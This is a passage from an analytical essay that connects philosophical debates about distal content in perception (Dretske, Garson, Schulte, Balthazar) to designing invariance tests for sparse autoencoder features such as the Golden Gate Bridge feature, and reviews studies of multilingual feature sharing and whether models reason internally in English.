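This deals with Ryder's longest list, which would differ from rat to rat. It is less clear that it shows the state represents the snake, because "a stimulus that learning has recruited" still describes something at the rat's sensory surface. To show that, Garson must also claim that the mechanism recruits these stimuli because they are signs of snakes.

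The appeal to learning also implies that an animal whose innate perceptual system cannot learn new routes would have no determinate distal content, and so could not misperceive anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this implausible and notes that Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement by 1988. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that learning doesn't guarantee that misrepresentation is possible anyway.

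Dan Lloyd kept the multiple routes but dropped the learning. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes Lloyd's example, a simple device called Squint that moves towards light. Squint has two light sensors whose fields of view cross, and its inner state r occurs only when both sensors fire. A light at the crossing sets off both sensors, but so does a pair of lights elsewhere, one in each field. Lloyd holds that r represents a single event on which both sensors depend or, if there are several such events, the one most probable given r. On this view, r represents a light at the crossing and is in error when a pair of lights produces it.

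Aizawa replies that dominoes can meet Lloyd's conditions. One falling domino knocks over two others, a fourth falls only if both of those do, and a further row starts a motor. The fall of the fourth domino carries information about the fall of the first but doesn't represent it the way a thought would.

He also considers a person who can hear with only one ear. This person recognises voices and trumpets much as other people do, yet seems to have only one channel. Lloyd could count the many nerve cells that respond to the ear's vibrations as separate channels. But sound reaches all of these cells through the eardrum, so the event on which they converge would be the eardrum's movement, and the person's idea of a trumpet solo would be an idea of their own ear.

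### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte starts from Karen Neander's theory of perceptual content, which holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A system has the function of doing something if earlier systems of its kind did it and natural selection favoured them partly because they did. Neander's standard example is the T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain, which become active when something small and elongated moves in the direction of its length, as a worm does.

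The distality problem arises here too. Toads benefited from responding to worms, but they responded to worms by responding to patterns of light on the retina. Neander accepts that if selection favours a system for doing one thing by means of another, the system has the function of doing both. So the T5(2) cells have the function of responding to both the worm and its image on the retina.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps Neander's framework and adds three conditions, the first of which is that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. An object 1 cm high activates the toad's cells both when its image takes up 2° of the visual field and when it takes up 32°. By the formula for visual angle, these correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. No single type of image is present every time, so Schulte concludes that the object is the only normal cause, meaning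 a cause that is always present when the system works as it did when selection favoured it.

Schulte's naturalness condition requires that a state represent the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. Without it, someone could still say that the cells represent "this pattern on the retina, or that one, or that one".

The remaining condition, immediacy, rules out causes that are too distant from the state. Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium. Redness and richness in potassium are both normal causes of the toad's state, and neither is a disjunction. Schulte chooses the more immediate cause, redness, so the toad's state represents something red.

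Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that the constancy condition requires an animal's ancestors to have used their capacity for constancy, not just had it, in conditions where the same object produced different stimuli. Suppose that an animal's visual system could compensate for changes in lighting, but its ancestors lived where the lighting never changed. Whenever the system helped them, the same colour and the same pattern of light were present together, so both would be normal causes.

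### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Garson's first objection is that Schulte's argument for constancy mechanisms supports a wider conclusion than he draws. The usual examples of constancy involve only one sense, such as vision. Dretske's argument covers any mechanism that turns various inputs into one state, including one that puts a rat in the same state whether it sees, hears or touches a snake. Schulte gives the same reason as Dretske for thinking that constancy leads to distal content, and that reason applies to all of these mechanisms. He gives no further reason for restricting the conclusion to constancies.

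Schulte could answer that he set out to explain only sensory perception. Garson anticipates this and replies that, other things being equal, a theory is better if it explains more cases by the same principle. This makes the objection fairly mild, since a narrow theory can still be true of the cases it covers.

Garson next objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, since Schulte adds it only because his theory would give the wrong answer without it. Dretske relies instead on the fact that some animals can learn new routes. Ryder's point about jade makes the difficulty worse, because it shows that a general rule against disjunctions would be false. Schulte's rule applies only to perception, but Ryder suggests that colour concepts may also be disjunctive, and we perceive colours.

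The final objection, from Garson, is that choosing between "red" and "rich in potassium" is not part of the distality problem, since both are properties of the same insect. He says the problem concerns only which object a state represents. He is right about the insects, but some causes that are too distant to be what a state represents are separate objects. The doorbell's button is a separate object from the bell, so a theory of distal content has to exclude it, and the immediacy condition would do so.

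In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and that Garson's Dretskean alternative is not viable. He raises two problems for the alternative, the "empirical problem" and the "problem of changing response functions", both natural worries about a theory that depends so heavily on learning. Whether a perceptual system can keep recruiting new stimuli is an empirical question, and many animals that plainly see things at a distance may have systems that cannot. And if a mechanism acquires a new function whenever it learns a new trigger, then at any given time it has the function of responding to only a finite list of stimuli. Garson's claim about mechanisms shared by the whole species is meant to block this conclusion.

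Schulte can explain how a toad with a fixed visual system sees worms, but he needs a better reason for ruling out disjunctions. Garson doesn't need a rule against disjunctions, but his solution works only for animals that learn in the way it requires.

### A property that all the images share

Dretske and Schulte assume that the various stimuli have nothing simple in common. Balthazar argues that in perceptual constancy they often share something simple, because constancy mechanisms work by finding something in the stimulation that stays the same.

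His example uses the rule behind Gilchrist's grey card, that the brightest surface in view looks white. Two surfaces fill the view in this example. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half. The amount of light each sends to the eye is the amount falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
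|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

In the two evenly lit scenes, the viewer correctly sees A as white, although the light from A falls from 6 to 3. This is constancy, and no single amount of light from A is present in both scenes. But in both scenes A sends more light to the eye than B does. Being the brightest region in the image is a property of the stimulation, and it is present whenever a viewer who relies on the rule that the brightest region is white correctly sees a surface as white. It is therefore as much a normal cause of the experience as the white surface. In the uneven lighting, the white surface is not the brightest region, and the viewer sees the brightest region as white.

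Schulte's naturalness condition does not clearly help. Being the brightest region is a relation to other regions, not a disjunction. If relations count as less natural, the same problem affects the surface, because many surfaces get their colour from a relation too: their electrons absorb light only if its energy matches the gap between the electron's own level and a vacant one. The experience might instead represent the surface's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects, but reflectance might itself count as disjunctive because very different physical mechanisms can give surfaces the same reflectance. If naturalness leaves the two causes tied, the immediacy condition favours the wrong one, because the image is closer to the experience than the surface is.

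Balthazar uses a deliberately simple mechanism, but he holds that realistic models of colour constancy also rely on complex features of the stimulation. His argument is weaker where a system combines many unrelated cues. The stimuli may then have only one property in common, which is that the system treats them as signs of white, and specifying those stimuli could again require a long disjunction. The argument is weaker still across different senses, since a rattle and the outline of a snake share no pattern of brightness. This gives Dretske's wider class of routes an advantage that Garson does not mention.

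A network feature that responds to an object across many surface forms may still represent a disjunction of those forms, or a property the inputs share, instead of the object itself. The disjunctive reading becomes less plausible as the forms become more varied, and less plausible still if the feature can come to respond to new ones, because any fixed list of triggers is then incomplete. But even a very large set of forms may share some property that belongs to the inputs and not to the object. Whoever runs the test has to identify such properties and find cases where they occur without the object, or the object occurs without them.

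## Designing an invariance test for a network feature

A test of a network feature needs both comparisons from the size example. Replacing the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge with the Chinese one changes the input but keeps the subject, like seeing the person at two distances. The test also needs a text that uses the same name for something else, which keeps the input but changes the subject, like the stool with a matching image.

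Applying Burge's criterion to network features in this way is a reconstruction, since no published work seems to apply it to them by name. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) discusses Burge, but its topic is how a physical system comes to have representations at all. It points out that his account of objectification starts from sensory systems that already have the right causal connections to their surroundings. Applying the criterion to a feature therefore assumes that the feature is already the right sort of state, which a sceptic about text-trained models would dispute. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested colour, size and shape constancy in 155 models that accept images, but it measured their task performance, not the behaviour of their internal features.

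The closest published design is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It sets three requirements for a feature that supposedly responds to reasoning. The feature must fire much more on texts that contain reasoning than on other texts, must not fire on other texts merely because they contain words such as "therefore", and must stay stable when somebody rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. The last two requirements are the two halves of the size example in another form.

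### Five readings of one feature

Suppose that a feature has the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Before running anything, the tester should write down what else it might represent:

1. one word string, the English words "Golden Gate Bridge";
2. a translation class, meaning that name together with its counterparts in other languages and scripts;
3. a topic, such as the sights of San Francisco or large suspension bridges;
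4. texts about the bridge, a textual category that includes texts in any language and wording;
5. the bridge itself.

Philosophers have already urged interpretability researchers to test rival hypotheses about what a feature represents against each other. Williams and colleagues describe how Jacqueline Harding used criteria from theories of content to advise researchers on choosing experiments. They also describe her argument that researchers cannot use one established method for removing information from a model's activity to distinguish the content they have in mind from a confounding one.

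The word-string reading is less far-fetched than it may sound, because the sparsity penalty favours whatever recurs unchanged. Ma and colleagues show this in a simplified model. They write a model's activity on a text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every text of the kind, and g is everything that varies from one such text to the next, spread at random over k − 1 other directions with an average squared length of 1. A sparsity penalty of weight λ moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and wipes out any coordinate smaller than that. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that each coordinate loses 0.25. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the varying part covers 144 directions, its typical coordinate is only 1/12, or about 0.08, and almost all of it disappears. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the squared length that survives:

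b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

For 144 directions, u is 3 and less than 0.3 per cent can survive. For 16 directions, u is 1 and at most 48 per cent can survive. The model covers an idealised decoding step and leaves out how an autoencoder learns its directions, and Ma and colleagues offer it only as a reason to run experiments. But texts about the bridge share a name and differ in nearly everything else, so a "bridge" feature could be responding to the name rather than the bridge.

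### Five kinds of item

The test needs a set of short texts, or items, of five kinds. Each kind has its own way of going wrong.

Items that name the bridge in English should contain little else about it, as in "My cousin sent me a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge". If the sentence also mentions fog and San Francisco, a topic feature could respond to those words as well as to the name.

The same applies to items that give the name in another language. Encyclopedia sentences are convenient, and Templeton and colleagues used the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles as a basic check on their bridge feature. They first removed English text in brackets. This step is essential because a single English mention would let a word-string feature pass. But these sentences also give the city, the strait and the type of bridge. The choice of language matters too. A German item tests almost nothing, because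 German speakers also call the bridge "Golden Gate Bridge".

A description that omits the object's name must fit only one object, for example "the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay". The tester should ask the model which bridge the sentence is about and drop the items it gets wrong, since a feature can't respond to a subject that the model has failed to identify. The model processes text from left to right, so the feature can fire only after enough of the description has appeared. Adding a few neutral words at the end provides later tokens on which it can fire.

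The Golden Gate Bridge is an awkward subject for the fourth kind of item, the same name for something else. A sandwich called the Golden Gate Bridge is named after the bridge, so a model might well represent the bridge when it reads the menu, and the feature's firing would reveal little about whether it responds to the bridge or just the name. A name shared by coincidence works better, such as Cork, the Irish city, and cork, the bottle stopper, which look identical when they start a sentence.

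Ma and colleagues use a control that takes less work, called token injection. They find the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly, insert three of them into texts without reasoning, and check whether the feature now fires. In other versions they insert short sequences, or a token with the words that usually come before it. Between 45 and 90 per cent of their candidate features, depending on the model and data, responded to such insertions. The control works for reasoning because inserting the word "wait" doesn't add any reasoning to the text. But inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a soup recipe makes the recipe mention the bridge, so a feature that represents the bridge should fire. Injection therefore can't replace namesakes as a control for features that represent named things.

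A tester can find other things in the same topic by looking at nearby features in the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found that the features closest in direction to the bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park further off. These cover the topic of place, but the test also needs other bridges, especially since Chalmers counts their ability to activate the feature as a sign of fragility. The Bay Bridge is the hardest control because it is also a suspension bridge in San Francisco and so belongs to both topics.

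The tester should write all the items from knowledge of the subject, without copying texts on which the feature already fires, because copies are likely to repeat the same names and spellings. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, ask it for ten similar texts, and count the share on which the feature fires. This catches failures that nobody would see by reading the snippets. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, since people who rated a sample of the texts that failed called 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the original snippets, against 83 per cent for real activating snippets. Yet a feature could score 100 per cent on this measure without any invariance, because if all 15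 snippets contain the English name, the ten new texts very likely will too.

A pilot run should check that the test items are long enough to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues found that many features did not activate on shortened versions of their examples, and they excluded any feature that was inactive on more than a tenth of these snippets. An eight-word test item may also fail because it is too short.

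### What each reading predicts

| If the feature represents | Name in English | Name in another language | Description without the name | Same name for something else | Another thing in the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one word string | fires | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| a translation class | fires | fires | silent | fires, unless context matters | silent |
| a topic | fires | fires | fires | silent | fires |
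| texts about the thing | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| the thing itself | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |

Testing a feature only on English names can't distinguish between interpretations of what it represents, because they all predict that it will fire. If the feature also fires on names in other languages, that is evidence only against the interpretation that it represents a particular word string. Showing that it represents more than a name requires testing it on descriptions.

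The entry for the translation class and namesakes needs explaining because, by the middle of a model, activity at a word already reflects the words before it. A feature there could respond to "Cork" in a sentence about Ireland and to the city's name in Chinese, but not to "cork" meaning a stopper. It would still be a feature for a name, since it would fire only on some name for the city. Failure to fire on namesakes therefore counts against a plain name detector but not against one that uses context.

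The rows for "texts about the bridge" and "the bridge itself" are identical. More items of these kinds would not distinguish the two readings, because any text that mentions the bridge is also a text about the bridge. Even a perfect score on all five kinds would fit both readings.

### When a feature counts as firing

A feature has one activation per token, and the test needs one score per item. Ma and colleagues take the highest activation anywhere in the text:

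a(x) = max over t of f(x, t)

Here f(x, t) is the feature's activation at token t of text x. Unlike a sum over tokens, the maximum doesn't grow each time the name is repeated. It still tends to be higher in longer texts, because they have more tokens that might activate the feature strongly by chance, so the five kinds of item should be about equally long.

The score then needs a threshold, and zero is a poor one. Templeton and colleagues report that features become less specific as their activation weakens, and that setting small activations to zero can make them more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. A tester could use half of the feature's highest known activation, but that figure depends on how much text has been searched. It seems better to score a thousand or more ordinary texts unrelated to the subject and set the threshold so that, say, one in a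 hundred exceeds it. The tester has to fix the rule before anyone scores the items.

A test can also do without a threshold. Ma and colleagues compare two sets of texts by Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. If texts with inserted tokens average 6, the same texts without them average 2 and the pooled standard deviation is 4, then d is 1. They call a feature "token-driven" if d is at least 0.8 and statistically significant, and "context-dependent" if d is below 0.2. The drawback for an invariance test is that d measures an average shift, while a claim of constancy is about how often the response holds. A feature that rises a little on every text can have the same d as one that jumps on a third of them.

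### Sensitivity, specificity and the weak activations

Sensitivity is the share of inputs about the subject on which the feature fires. The tester should report it separately for each surface form, along with the lowest value. An average can hide a form on which the feature never fires, and it rises if the tester adds more forms on which the feature works. The lowest of many noisy estimates, however, tends to be too low. If a feature had a true sensitivity of 80 per cent on each of ten forms, with 50 items per form, its lowest result would average about 71 per cent. The tester should therefore report the number of items next to the lowest value.

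A low figure may also be due more to the autoencoder than to the model. Tian and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire because a narrower one, such as one for algebra, fires in its place. If the bridge feature does not fire on the Chinese items, the tester should check whether another feature for the bridge does. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider, which is a reason to run the test at more than one width.

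Specificity is how reliably the subject is present when the feature fires. (In medicine the word means something else, namely how often a test is negative in healthy people.) It depends heavily on how rare the subject is. Write π for the share of texts in which the bridge comes up, s for the sensitivity and q for the share of other texts on which the feature fires by mistake:

specificity = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

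Suppose the bridge comes up in one text out of 10,000, s is 73 per cent and q is 1 per cent. Specificity is then only about 0.7 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the texts on which the feature fires are unrelated to the bridge. For specificity to reach 88 per cent, q would have to fall to one in 100,000. A few hundred hand-written items are too few to measure an error rate that small, so the tester also has to sample texts on which the feature fired in ordinary use and check what they are about.

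Templeton and colleagues did this for four features, including the one for the bridge. They drew roughly a thousand activations of each from the data used to train the autoencoder, and had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate them on a four-point scale:

| Score | How the proposed description fits the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the words on which the feature fires |
| 2 | It relates only loosely to those words, or relates to the text close by |
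| 1 | It relates to the text vaguely, or only to a part further away |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with any of the text |

Strong activations all fitted the descriptions well, but weak ones fitted less well, and the researchers list several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect how confident the model is that the subject is present, or how central an example of the subject the input is. The autoencoder might also separate features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only when activations are weak.

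One critic noted from the same plots that most activations of the bridge feature are weak, and that the median text on which it fires is rated "irrelevant". On this view, the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the feature's rare, strong activations and leaves its usual activity unexplained. Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they note that the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. That is a fair reply if the weak activity is noise, but if later layers use it, the label describes only part of what the feature does. The calculation above also makes the critic's finding less surprising, because when a subject is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false activations than true ones. I think the criticism applies to the bare label but not to the more careful claim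 that activity above a stated threshold indicates the bridge, so a tester has good reason to include the threshold in the conclusion.

High ratings on this scale don't favour any one of the five readings either. A score of 3 for a passage containing "Golden Gate Bridge" is consistent with a feature for the words, for the translation class or for the bridge. The feature's strongest examples are mostly passages of that kind, so naming the feature after them means choosing a reading before the test begins. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which is about generating descriptions of features, lists some cautionary cases. One feature is described as "introduces contingencies", but its strongest token is consistently "sometimes", whatever the topic. Another, described as being about bad or unpleasant things, peaks on "nasty". Chalmers finds it "somewhat questionable" to interpret a feature inside Claude using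 Claude's own ratings of the texts. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand, and a tester should do the same, especially for texts in languages or wordings that the rater may handle badly.

### An invented example

The following figures are made up. A feature labelled with the name of a bridge is tested on 50 items of each kind. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for each true rate.

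| Kind of item | Fires on | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in English | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Name in another language | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| Description without the name | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Same name for something else | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19–44% |
| Another thing in the topic | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6–24% |

The overall sensitivity is an incomplete summary because it depends on which items are in the set. The feature fires on 109 of 150 items about the bridge, in several languages, a sensitivity of 73 per cent. Four more languages at the same rate as those already tested would raise this to 273 of 350, or 78 per cent, without any change in the feature. The minimum would stay at 40 per cent. Specificity also depends on the items. It is 84 per cent here, because the bridge is present in 109 of the 130 texts on which the feature fires, but leaving out the namesakes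 would raise it to 95 per cent.

A simple way to compare the readings is to count the items each one predicts wrongly. If the feature represents the bridge, it should fire on all the items of the first three kinds and on none of the others, which gives 2 + 9 + 30 + 15 + 6 = 62 wrong predictions. If it represents a translation class and uses context, it should also not fire on descriptions, which gives 2 + 9 + 20 + 15 + 6 = 52. The word string gives 104 and the topic 100, so the translation class has the fewest wrong predictions.

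The good result across languages doesn't affect this order, because both readings predict that the feature fires on the 50 items in other languages. If it had fired on all of them, each reading would have had nine fewer wrong predictions, for totals of 53 and 43, and the gap would still be ten. The two readings differ only in their predictions for the descriptions. If the feature had fired on 40 descriptions instead of 20, the bridge reading would be well ahead, with 42 wrong predictions to 72.

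The namesakes distinguish a translation class that ignores context from one that uses it. A class that ignores context should fire on all of them, but this feature is silent on 35, so that hypothesis gets 72 items wrong and does worse than the bridge hypothesis. Without the namesakes, the two versions of the translation class would have scored the same, and a tester could have kept believing that the feature only detects a name. But the feature does fire on 15 namesakes, far more than on other things in the topic, which a feature purely for the bridge should not do.

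A different threshold could have changed which reading fits best. With the threshold halved, the same feature might fire on 50, 48, 39, 31 and 27 items. The topic would then be the best of the five readings, with 67 wrong predictions compared with 71 for the bridge. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the counts can therefore choose the conclusion. Reporting the counts at several thresholds guards against this.

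Even at the original threshold, the translation class leads only narrowly. That lead depends on the feature firing on fewer than half of the descriptions. The observed rate is 40 per cent, but its range runs from 28 to 54 per cent. With 200 descriptions and the same rate, the range would narrow to 33 to 47 per cent, entirely below half. If there is time to write more items, descriptions would be more useful than names in another language.

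## Testing a feature across languages

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature on languages other than English. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, removed any English in brackets, and ranked the features by their average activation on each sentence. The bridge feature came first in all six examples they printed. About 12 million of the autoencoder's 34 million features were live, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

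### Six sentences about one bridge

The conclusions we can draw from the result depend on the test sentences. The paper prints the opening of each sentence, and these differ in how they name the bridge and in what else they mention.

| Language | Form of the name | Other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | translated | San Francisco, California, suspension bridge |
| Japanese | transliterated, then translated | San Francisco Bay, west coast of America |
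| Korean | transliterated, then translated | California, suspension bridge |
| Russian | translated | San Francisco, suspension bridge |
| Vietnamese | translated, in two versions | suspension bridge, a strait one mile wide |
| Greek | transliterated | suspension bridge, the strait's name in translation |

A transliterated name spells out the English sounds in another script. The Greek sentence has "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, so a model that has learned which Greek letters correspond to which English ones could recognise the name without having learned anything about the bridge. The Russian sentence translates the name's meaning instead, as "Golden Gates Bridge". The Russian name sounds nothing like the English, so the feature's response to it is better evidence that the feature doesn't just detect one string of words. A feature for the translation class would fire on both the Greek and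 Russian names.

The other clues in the sentences also make it possible that the feature represents a topic rather than the bridge itself. A feature for the sights of San Francisco could fire on the Chinese, Japanese and Russian sentences even if they left out the bridge's name. The check can't rule this out because it has no items that give only the name and none about the Bay Bridge.

Chinese also allows a test that English does not, because the Golden Gate Bridge coincidentally shares its Chinese name, 金門大橋, with a bridge that opened in 2022 on the Kinmen islands, which Taiwan governs. If the model has learned about the Kinmen bridge, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should not activate on a Chinese sentence about the Kinmen bridge once the context makes clear which one is meant.

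The feature can rank first in a language without responding strongly. If it averaged 5 on the English sentence and 1 on the Korean one, it would still rank first in Korean as long as every other feature averaged less than 1. Templeton and colleagues describe the responses as strong, but to show that they are constant, we would need to compare each language's activation with the English one. We would also need to test more sentences. For six successes out of six, the lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 61 per cent, and that assumes a random sample of sentences, which these are not.

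Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure. It is difficult to produce texts about a subject without bias. A feature may also represent something narrower than its description suggests, and so not respond reliably to texts that fit the description. They expect both problems to get worse as features become more abstract.

### Words and tokens that look alike

A confound is anything other than the subject itself that could produce the same result. The simplest confound between languages is similar spelling. Cognates, such as "music" and Spanish "música", look alike because they have a common origin, so a feature for the English word might fire on the Spanish one because of its spelling. Some names, such as "San Francisco", are spelled the same in English, German, French and Spanish.

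If a feature fires on 90 per cent of the Dutch and Spanish items but only 40 per cent of the Korean and Thai ones, resemblance to English may explain the difference. To control for this, the tester should choose subjects whose names are unrelated across languages. Germany is a good choice because it is Allemagne in French, Niemcy in Polish and Saksa in Finnish. The tester should also run every item through the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and drop any item that shares a token with the English name if that token could identify the subject.

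When two languages spell a word identically, no analysis of the model's response can show which language its activity belongs to. For this reason, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, separately counted words such as "water", which is the same in English and Dutch. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) deliberately uses strings that could be either Spanish or Portuguese in an experiment. It predicts that activity for these strings will fall between the two languages in the layers that keep languages apart, and that its link to either language will weaken in the middle layers.

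Shared tokens can't fully explain what models carry over between languages. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Pires and colleagues that an early multilingual model transferred what it had learned even between languages with no vocabulary in common.

Serbian allows a cleaner test, because Serbs write their language in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning. He took 300 sentences from a set of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. For each pair of texts he compared the sets of features that fired at the last token, A and B, by their Jaccard index:

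J = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B or both)

His autoencoders have about 10 to 20 features active at a time. If 15 features fire on each of two texts and the texts share 10, J is 10/20, or 0.50.

| What changes between the two texts | Average J |
|---|---|
| script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| language and wording, same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
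| script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| everything, including meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

With 15 features active on each text, an overlap of 0.39 means that the two texts share eight or nine of them, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. So a good part of the activity stays the same when the texts have only their meaning in common. The overlap is highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reaches 0.57, and falls towards the output.

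Karne also cites a study by Verma and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. When they took text in languages normally written in other scripts and rewrote it in the Latin alphabet, largely different features fired. Karne's explanation is that such rewritten text is mostly artificial and rare in training data, whereas Serbs use both alphabets. If he is right, a tester should switch only between scripts that people actually use for a language.

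### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Overlap between sets of features doesn't show that any single feature represents the same thing in each language. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this by looking for features that represent a particular concept, such as plural number, past tense or masculine gender. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages.

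For each concept and language they first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of the model's middle layer and predicts, for example, whether a sentence contains a plural. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the probe's answer:

effect of a feature ≈ (slope of the answer with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature's activation)

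The change is the difference in the feature's activation between a sentence that has the concept and a comparison sentence that lacks it. Suppose a feature's activation falls from 4 to 1 when a plural becomes a singular, and the probe's score for "plural" changes by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect on the score is 0.5 × (−3), or −1.5. The researchers used a more accurate version of this calculation, which averages the slope over several intermediate points.

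They kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language and compared the lists. The overlap, measured in the same way as Karne's, reached 50 per cent, so two languages could share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it. The two models gave similar results, which suggests that a model doesn't need balanced training text to develop shared features.

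Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, which lowered the average accuracy of the probes for Llama to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. They could also often switch, for example, a verb's tense by changing a single feature while the model was translating.

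On average, two different concepts shared only 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features, so the overlap is not just a result of the same features appearing on every list. Singular number and masculine gender shared far more, 40.6 per cent, but many languages express these two together, as French does in "il".

This is strong evidence that one feature can respond to a concept across languages with very different surface forms. But such a response doesn't show that the feature represents a property of things. Grammatical gender is mainly a property of words. The word for "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French, and nothing about the moon explains the difference. A feature that fires on masculine words in 15 languages therefore represents a property of words, even though it is invariant across languages.

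### English or a neutral medium

If Chinese and English sentences activate the same feature, the model must represent them in some shared form. Researchers disagree about whether it in effect translates the Chinese into English or turns both languages into concepts that belong to neither. If it translates, the bridge feature might respond to the English words "Golden Gate Bridge" even though the foreign sentences seemed to rule that out, because a Chinese sentence might produce an internal equivalent of those words.

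The dispute goes back largely to a 2024 paper on Llama-2 by Chris Wendler and colleagues, and later authors disagree about which side it supports. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites it as evidence that Llama uses English as a "pivot language". *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) groups it with work by Wu and colleagues as support for the opposite view. Brinkmann and colleagues, who include Wendler, give an intermediate reading in which the model works with concepts, but in a space closer to English than to other languages.

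Schut and colleagues defend the English view with a method called the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the final layer's vector into a probability for each token, and the logit lens applies this step early, to the vector h of a middle layer:

p = softmax(W · h)

W is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by h gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is a rough translation of the middle layer into words.

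When Llama-3.1-70B was writing a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed English words for the water, the lake and the sun before the French ones, but not for small words such as "le" and "du". Schut and colleagues then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the lens showed a word's English equivalent. In Mandarin, where shared spellings can't inflate the count, the share was 71 per cent for Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent for Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent for Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four.

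The weakness of this evidence is that the logit lens can only output tokens. A state that belonged to no language would still be decoded as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word might well be English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the result depends on the method by applying several to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Besides the logit lens, they used a "tuned" lens, which is trained to correct for the difference between middle and final layers. Their third method, which doesn't use tokens, treats each language's activations as a cloud of points and calculates which cloud a new activation most probably belongs to.

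The methods disagreed systematically. The plain logit lens gave much more weight to English than the clouds did, while the tuned lens favoured the language of the task. An activation can evidently lie among the French ones and still decode as an English word. Bayazit and colleagues note that they have no independent way of knowing a model's internal language, so they can't say which method is right. The clouds may also reflect script or tokenization as well as language. The models in the study were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

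Some evidence that models work internally in English doesn't depend on the logit lens. Schut and colleagues steered a model's French or German output towards a topic more effectively with a direction computed from English sentences than with one computed from sentences in the output language. They argue that the source language wouldn't have mattered if the model's internal medium were neutral. But English directions might also work better because the model has seen more English and represents its words with less noise. They also found that the directions for one topic were fairly similar across languages. And they could blend the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and another language without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that the model represents the fact and the language partly separately.

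I think the compromise reading fits best, that the middle layers hold content largely shared across languages but in a form closer to the main training language. That language doesn't have to be English, since *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese. It also reports that researchers found language-neutral concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

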